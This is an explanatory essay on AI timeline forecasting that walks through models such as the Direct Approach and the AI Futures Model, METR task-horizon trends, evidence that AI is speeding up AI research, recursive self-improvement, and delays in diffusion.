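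Critics at the time mostly attacked the anchors. The evolution anchor is easy to criticise because it treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the more useful criticism that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range wide enough to include threefold growth would have put much more probability on the early 2030s.

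### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) tried to find the target without relying on biology. It assumed, much as in Alan Turing's imitation game, that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled human's, the model must be at least as competent. A model that could write whole scientific papers indistinguishable from real ones could presumably do much of what scientists do.

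They connected this idea to computation through a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is never fully predictable. As N and D grow, L approaches E. The gap between L and E measures how much evidence each token (a word or part of one) provides that a machine wrote the text. If the gap halves, an ideal judge needs about twice as many tokens to be confident.

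Human judges need more text than an ideal judge would to tell a model's writing from a person's. The central guess in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is 53 times as much, and the model's text has to pass as human for somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. These two guesses determine the loss the AI model has to reach, and the scaling law gives the computation needed to reach it. The result is an upper bound because a model can be competent without imitating people, just as a Go program can beat every human without playing like one. Epoch therefore scaled the requirement down before comparing it with projected spending, chip prices and algorithms.

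In 2023 the default settings of Epoch's model gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI. Epoch later raised its growth rates for spending and algorithms, and the last published version gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch presented these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its researchers' overall views.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute showed how much the date depended on those growth rates. They kept the 2023 model but replaced its figures for spending and algorithms with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' figures and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. The largest cause was the difference in forecasts of spending on training runs, which Epoch expected to grow by 34–91% a year and the superforecasters by 6–11%. The tournament closed before some of the research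 that Epoch used was available.

The Direct Approach now has a more basic problem because it infers ability from how well a model predicts text, and much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which text-prediction loss doesn't capture. Forecasters can also now test agents on work similar to the work they want to forecast, so they have less need to infer ability from loss or from comparisons with the brain.

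### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 keeps effective compute from the earlier forecasts but takes its target from METR's measurements. It relates task horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. A user chooses the horizon an automated coder would need, and the trend gives the corresponding effective compute. The model then projects when a leading company will have that much.

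This extra step matters because the inputs to progress may not keep growing at the same rate. If investment, chip production or recruitment slows, effective compute grows more slowly and the date moves later. If AI speeds up research, the date moves earlier. A straight line through METR's chart can't represent either change.

The model has three stages:

- In the first, AI takes over more and more coding, until it reaches the automated coder.
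- In the second, AI improves at research taste until it reaches the superhuman AI researcher. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly it improves, and how much faster coding helps. A company with unlimited programmers may still have to wait for chips on which to run its experiments.
- In the third, often called takeoff, AI does all the research and improves itself. One milestone in this stage is superintelligence, which the modellers define as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The stage ends as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

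Takeoff is fast if AI's research taste improves more quickly than new ideas become harder to find. In the median case, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last, so progress slows unless compute is added. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Individual runs range from a takeoff that takes months to one that stalls until the company gets more chips.

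Data support only some of the inputs, and the modellers describe the rest as intuitive guesses. They also adjust the results. In December, Lifland added about a year and a half to his median to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

A model's structure can affect its forecast more than the data does. With Lifland's median inputs, the model that accompanied *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031, about five years later. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the compute that experiments need. Revised estimates, mainly of how task horizons grow, added the last year.

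### Exponential or faster

The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. Each doubling of the horizon takes the same time on an exponential trend but less time than the last on a superexponential one, where the horizon can become infinite on a finite date.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-year after about 22 months, instead of 30 on the exponential trend, and 100 years after 33 months instead of 59. It becomes infinite after 43 months. Raising the target from a work-year to 100 years therefore delays the date by about 11 months instead of 29.

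Kokotajlo prefers the superexponential curve for a theoretical reason. Roughly, an AI with a one-month horizon is a better choice than a human programmer for tasks much shorter than a month and a worse choice for much longer ones. An AI that beat people at coding tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, but an exponential trend gives a finite horizon on every date. If such an AI will exist one day, the trend must eventually grow faster than exponentially or jump.

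Cotra's point about divisible projects leads to a similar prediction. Her METR colleague Tom suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. The two times are nearly the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but a year's work for one person may take a team only weeks. If team time is the better measure, steady progress in team time would make the horizon in solo time rise sharply, starting at about the length the best agents reached in early 2026.

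Both arguments concern where the curve must end up, and neither gives a date for the bend. The historical data support a bend less than these arguments do. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a superexponential curve. Growth has been faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo himself leaned against reading that as the start of the bend. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, which his theory doesn't explain. A more likely cause was that companies had begun to devote much more of their training compute to reinforcement learning. They can't keep raising that share once it is most of the total, so he expected growth to fall back towards its older rate.

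*METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) predicts the same slowdown, in 2026 or 2027, but takes the current rate as a sign that AGI is about three years away at the median. METR's fitted rate had not slowed by October 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, almost the same as in January. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because METR had no horizon estimates for several of the newest models.

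How much the shape of the trend matters depends on its pace. With Kokotajlo's other December 2025 inputs unchanged, an exponential trend delayed the projected arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon doubled every four months, as it had recently, the projected date was 2030.

### The April 2026 revision

The group's first quarterly update is a test of how sensitive the forecasts are to their inputs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland cut his doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

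The basic formula can separate Kokotajlo's two changes. GPT-5's first published 80% horizon was 25 minutes, in August 2025. On a plain exponential trend from that point, with 2,000 working hours to a year, his inputs give these dates:

| Doubling time | Three-year requirement | One-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | December 2031 | March 2031 |
| 4 months | March 2030 | September 2029 |

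The faster pace alone brings the date forward by 21 months, and the easier target alone by 9 months. These dates are all later than Kokotajlo's because his model also includes a superexponential trend and AI help with research. His actual revision of about a year and a half also reflects METR's new task set and results from newer models.

The evidence for the two changes was very different. The doubling time came down because METR had published a faster trend and new models had kept to it. According to the AI Futures Project, the required horizon came down from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. That may be a reasonable judgement from someone who follows coding agents closely, but no measurement connects the model's performance with that reduction.

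### Uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the target, because it was unclear which task horizon an automated coder needs and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend is superexponential (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

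wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift of an automated coder − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growing uplift minus 1 from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's estimated arrival in May 2028.

The target matters much less for uplift than for task horizons. The automated coder has an uplift of 32 in the full model's median case, and using that figure adds only about four months. The uncertainty is now in the current uplift. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, raising the current uplift from 1.2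 to 4 moves the date from May 2029 to September 2027.

The doubling time relies on similar surveys. Anthropic staff reported uplifts of 1.25 and 4 about seven months apart, which implies a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above the usual trend. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias would distort the growth rate less than the level. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

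Another objection, from a reader's comment under the update, is that uplift measures people working with AI, whereas an automated coder has to work without them. If a project still needs a programmer for one essential step, the company can't dismiss all its programmers, however much AI speeds up the other steps. The full model accounts for this by estimating the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and assumes that this share will eventually reach 100%. It can't show that the last few tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

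The other new measure is the leading AI developer's yearly revenue, which the modellers relate to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which took about a year. The modellers expected revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. Companies report revenue more reliably than programmers report their own speed, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

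All three measures gave similar dates for the automated coder, and the group weighted them to produce one forecast, with the most weight on uplift. Each forecaster then adjusted the result. Lifland and colleagues reported these dates, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
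| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo took the agreement between the methods as some reason for more confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the inputs were independent, but the same people chose them, and they already had dates in mind. The group acknowledged that it might have unintentionally favoured its existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs. The three forecasters' medians are only about two years apart, while their 90% dates differ by forty years. They largely agree about what happens if present trends continue but disagree about how likely those trends are to break.

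## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Model simulates in detail how AI brings the arrival date closer by doing a growing share of AI research. A short formula is enough to show how large the effect can be.

### How a rising pace shortens the wait

Suppose the pace of progress grows exponentially. The wait is then:

T = ln(1 + gG/r) / g

T is the wait in years, and G is the progress still needed, measured in years at the old pace. Today's pace is r times the old one, and it grows at a continuous yearly rate of g. If the pace doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69.

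After t years the pace is r·e^(gt), so the total progress by year T is r(e^(gT) − 1)/g. Setting that total equal to G and solving for T gives the formula. If the pace is constant, g is zero and the wait is G/r.

The table gives the wait in years for three values of G.

| Progress needed, in years at the old pace | Pace doubles once, then stays constant | Pace starts at the old rate and doubles every year | Pace starts at twice the old rate and doubles every year |
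|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 15 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Doubling the pace of research once halves every wait, but doubling it every year shortens long waits the most, cutting thirty years to less than five. Suppose two forecasters disagree tenfold about how much progress is still needed, so that one expects it to take three years at today's pace and the other thirty. With yearly doubling, their dates would be less than three years apart. For anyone who expects the pace to keep doubling, the growth rate g therefore matters more than the exact target.

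The growth rate can also be negative. If the pace of progress doubled once and then halved every three years, all future progress would add up to only 8.7 years of progress at the old pace, so research would never reach a target that was ten years away at that pace.

A forecaster can easily count the same speed-up twice. G has to be the distance measured at the pace research would have without AI's help, but METR's recent doubling times already include whatever help AI gave, and the AI Futures Project's dates include future help as well. It would be a mistake to halve a wait estimated from either source because "AI has doubled the pace".

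### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on r is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

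METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

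Other reasonable analyses of the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If ten years of progress at the old pace remain and there is no further acceleration, the wait is 5.3 years at a factor of 1.9 and 7.1 years at a factor of 1.4.

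The result also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise steady progress. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors besides AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

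Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The public scores are reasonable evidence that progress has sped up, but readers have to trust METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

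The finding matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

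### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Researchers are only one of several inputs, so doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling what they get done, and Cotra estimates how much more.

Cotra measures overall progress by the growth of effective compute. Training compute grew no faster than before, so better algorithms had to supply the whole speed-up. If algorithms previously supplied a share s of progress, they had to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for overall progress to double. That is three times as fast if the share was a half, and 2.5 times if it was two-thirds. Her own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

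Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that, after several months of faster progress, the labour uplift needed today may be about tenfold, though she calls the number very uncertain. A tenfold uplift means each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and coding done in every calendar day. This is much more useful than having ten times the staff, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring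 any number of people.

Her result is sensitive to its inputs. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and algorithms used to supply half of it, algorithms have to improve 1.8 times as fast. That takes an uplift of about 3.2, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The required uplift also depends on the weight given to labour. Speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5-fold takes an uplift of 6.3 with equal weights, 3.7 if labour's weight is 0.7, and 21 if it is 0.3.

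Cotra finds some support in reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own uplift at about 12 in October 2026. These figures come from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

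Most other estimates are lower. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. That does not amount to an eightfold rise in research, but in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that it implies an individual uplift above 2 under standard economic assumptions.

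### Other explanations for the speed-up

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend. Tadepalli thinks this very unlikely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive should want to give them more compute.

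Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate the effect of extra experimental compute. In that model, doubling compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's help to researchers stayed the same. In Cotra's formula, the same extra compute would halve the labour uplift needed, for example from 9 to 4.5. Tadepalli therefore expects experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does. AI may still have indirectly caused some of the extra compute, if Anthropic bought it because its researchers could now make better use of it. Whether the acceleration comes from compute or AI assistance matters for forecasts because extra chips cost money and take time to build.

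Tadepalli also doubts the self-reports. An uplift of 7 would account for most of METR's estimate in Greenblatt's model, but he calculates that a company with that uplift should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. This follows if doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the staff. Seven times the speed is then worth 49 times the staff, so losing the AI would be as bad as losing 48 of every 49 researchers. He calculates that the company should also prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing the AI. He suspects that few Anthropic researchers would agree to either trade.

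When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

That figure probably understates AI's whole contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. If the older model provided an uplift of 1.4, for example, the total would be about 1.8. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be only slightly higher than 1.3. People may give larger answers when a survey asks for multiples. He notes that someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim an improvement of 1,100%.

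Google DeepMind's recovery is also evidence against AI speeding up AI research by a very large amount. In the six months to November, its public models went from well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic to competitive again. If better internal AI gave the leaders a compounding advantage, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli acknowledges that a gap between the companies' internal models may remain.

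### When acceleration sustains itself

Even an accurate estimate of r doesn't determine g. AI can become a useful tool that doubles the rate of progress, which then stays at the new level, or each improvement can make the next one come faster.

The mathematician I. J. Good expected the second outcome in 1964. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, quotes his argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". "Unquestionably" is too strong, because even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

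They ask when acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in human labour or training compute. Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In simplified notation, the condition is:

a + b × c > 1

- a is the elasticity of new algorithmic improvements to the efficiency already achieved. It is low when earlier discoveries leave only hard problems.
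- b is the elasticity of new improvements to AI capability.
- c is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose the sum is 0.9. When efficiency doubles, the flow of improvements rises only 1.87-fold, so the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by about 7%. If the sum is 1.1, the flow rises 2.14-fold and the growth rate increases by about 7%. Growth is exponential only if the sum is exactly 1.

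In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that a alone isn't enough. The question is whether b × c, the feedback through better AI, can make up the difference.

Researchers can't observe these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition using quantities that are easier to estimate:

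return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and compute. Efficiency and effort had each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The figure 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when its effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The condition therefore holds if one more index point raises research effort by at least 15%.

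For a rough estimate of the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, AI had no clear positive effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

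The 9% estimate is less clearly below the threshold than it seems, because the threefold yearly gain in efficiency refers mainly to pretraining, and some estimates for the whole development process are higher. The table shows the results with Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate and with a tenfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, leaving the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point (1 is self-sustaining) |
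|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

At the highest rate, the loop would already sustain itself. But other likely errors make the loop look stronger than it is. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported uplift of 4 very likely too high, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour and compute count equally, as Cotra assumes, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort. The gain is then about 4% per point, too little to sustain the loop in any row. Research effort has also probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would imply a lower return to research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

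METR's finding of doubled progress can't establish whether AI has crossed the threshold. In a similar model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a system can cross the threshold before anyone can see an acceleration, and can also progress rapidly while staying below it.

### How strong the feedback is

Sceptics rely on lower estimates of how much AI helps research. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites Cunningham and colleagues' model and calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That model's central figures imply a shortfall of less than twofold. If its other inputs are unchanged, Naam's range implies that research effort would grow 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over the 16 index points, instead of fourfold. These gains are modest, but close to the uplift that Tadepalli infers from OpenAI's survey.

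Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of OpenAI's research, that each further gain takes much more compute and money, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. He wrote in September 2026, before METR published its assessment, and his argument about acceleration is now much weaker, at least for Anthropic. His argument about cost has held up better. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

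Smith also reports an opposing argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics. AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems within a few years, because it could practise on problems with checkable answers, try persistently and connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel thinks AI research has the same properties, and that automated researchers would work about ten times as fast as people. The comparison is a good reason to expect sudden improvement in parts of AI research that a program can score quickly. It is less convincing for ideas that researchers can test only by training a large model, since thinking faster doesn't shorten the training run.

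The loop could also sustain itself for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no compute, overall efficiency would at most double, because the other stage would still use as much as before. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, low-level software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

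Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many discoveries are useful only at large scale, a company with a fixed supply of chips would gain less and less from new ones, however good its automated researchers were. Data could become a similar constraint. But better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so a feedback loop that stalls with fixed resources might continue with growing ones. That wider loop would be slower, because factories and power plants take years to build.

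In a note on the work, two of its contributors at METR (2026) wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week of METR's publication. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, about the speedup that 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index slope would give. This put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

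All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. This was a large change for Lifland, whose August median for the less demanding automated coder had been January 2030. The forecasters give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

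| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Extend staff's self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI helped a year earlier |
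| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line forecast is the most informative because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, which means g is zero in the simple formula. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 therefore doesn't require self-sustaining growth, but it does require that the recent pace is real and that research taste improves along with test scores.

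The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them use data from Anthropic, so if the company's progress since late 2025 was exceptional or mismeasured, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason. The February date is the least convincing, because the model behind it gave the observed result a probability below 4%. The model probably contains an error, and discarding the runs that didn't match the result does not correct it. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

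METR's work is not enough to support the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI. Tadepalli points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, and that its findings are not evidence that an automated researcher could soon produce AI that beats experts in every other field. That step may depend on data from outside AI research, which better algorithms alone can't supply. Someone who already expected progress to stall at that point has no reason to change their mind because of METR's findings.

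Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the strength of the loop itself. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published in late November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he discussed the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data, until ten years of progress took perhaps six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence in this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Patel summarises his view as about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He considers it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects the resulting acceleration to remove many of the limits of current systems, such as their need for far more data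 than people.

The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that even Erdil's figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Their expectations for later years differ much more. Erdil sees a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every expert within about two years, but his median for full automation is 2040.

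## Allowing for the delay between capability and social change

The forecasts of November 2026 give dates for what AI will be able to do. A hospital, court or factory could still be working much as it does now on the forecast date, because nobody has built the product it needs, or because its managers haven't bought it or changed how their staff work. The spread of a technology into use, which economists call diffusion, often took decades with earlier technologies. To get a date for social change, a forecaster has to estimate this delay separately and add it to the date forecast for the capability.

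### From invention to reorganised work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor break the process into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which adoption spreads and organisations, habits and laws adapt. The table compares AI examples from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference with the electrification of factories.

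| Stage | AI | Electric power in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Practical generators (dynamos) and motors |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Public power stations, and motors that factories could buy |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | One large motor in place of the steam engine |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | A small motor on each machine, and a new factory layout |

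The economic historian Paul David set out the factory case in *Computer and Dynamo* and in a 1990 article. Economists were then puzzled that computers had spread so widely while productivity grew so slowly. David replied that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet around 1900, according to David's figures, which *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT* repeats, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

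In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners stacked the factory on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, as History News Network describes in its account of David's work. When electric motors became available, many owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, according to *On the Dynamo and Email*. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was organized. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run them independently. Motors supplied about half of factory power by around 1920, and the effect on productivity became clear over the next decade, some forty years after the first power stations.

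David's main explanation for the wait was that the old factories still worked, so replacing them wasn't profitable. The IMF (2025) adds a reason that also applies to steam and computers, which is that a new technology starts in a small part of the economy. If a sector that produces 2% of output becomes 10% more productive every year, the whole economy gains only 0.2% a year.

Forty years is a poor estimate of the delay for AI, however, because much of that time went into building power stations and laying cables. AI companies can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day they release it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), but argue that access is only one step and the slower ones remain. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

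Later events are less favourable to their case. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the type of model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. That one product change removed a barrier that had lasted most of a year. The guide also cites ChatGPT's growth from 100 million users to only about 200 million in the following year as a sign that early enthusiasm fades. But OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, so the slow growth didn't last. These user counts don't measure how much anyone's work has changed.

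### The argument for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. They call AI a "normal" technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that its effects will be small. Their argument also doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. They wrote in the guide that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

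They mainly argue that many limits on what AI can achieve lie outside the AI. US air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of not modernising it. Better software has existed for a long time, but many organisations share the system and it can't stop working for a day, so the difficulty is coordinating its replacement. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the slow parts slow. In law, competition can cancel out the time saved, because a dispute may not end any sooner if both sides can produce twice as many documents.

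They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. Better technical design wouldn't remove an external limit, no matter who does the designing. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does become able to improve itself.

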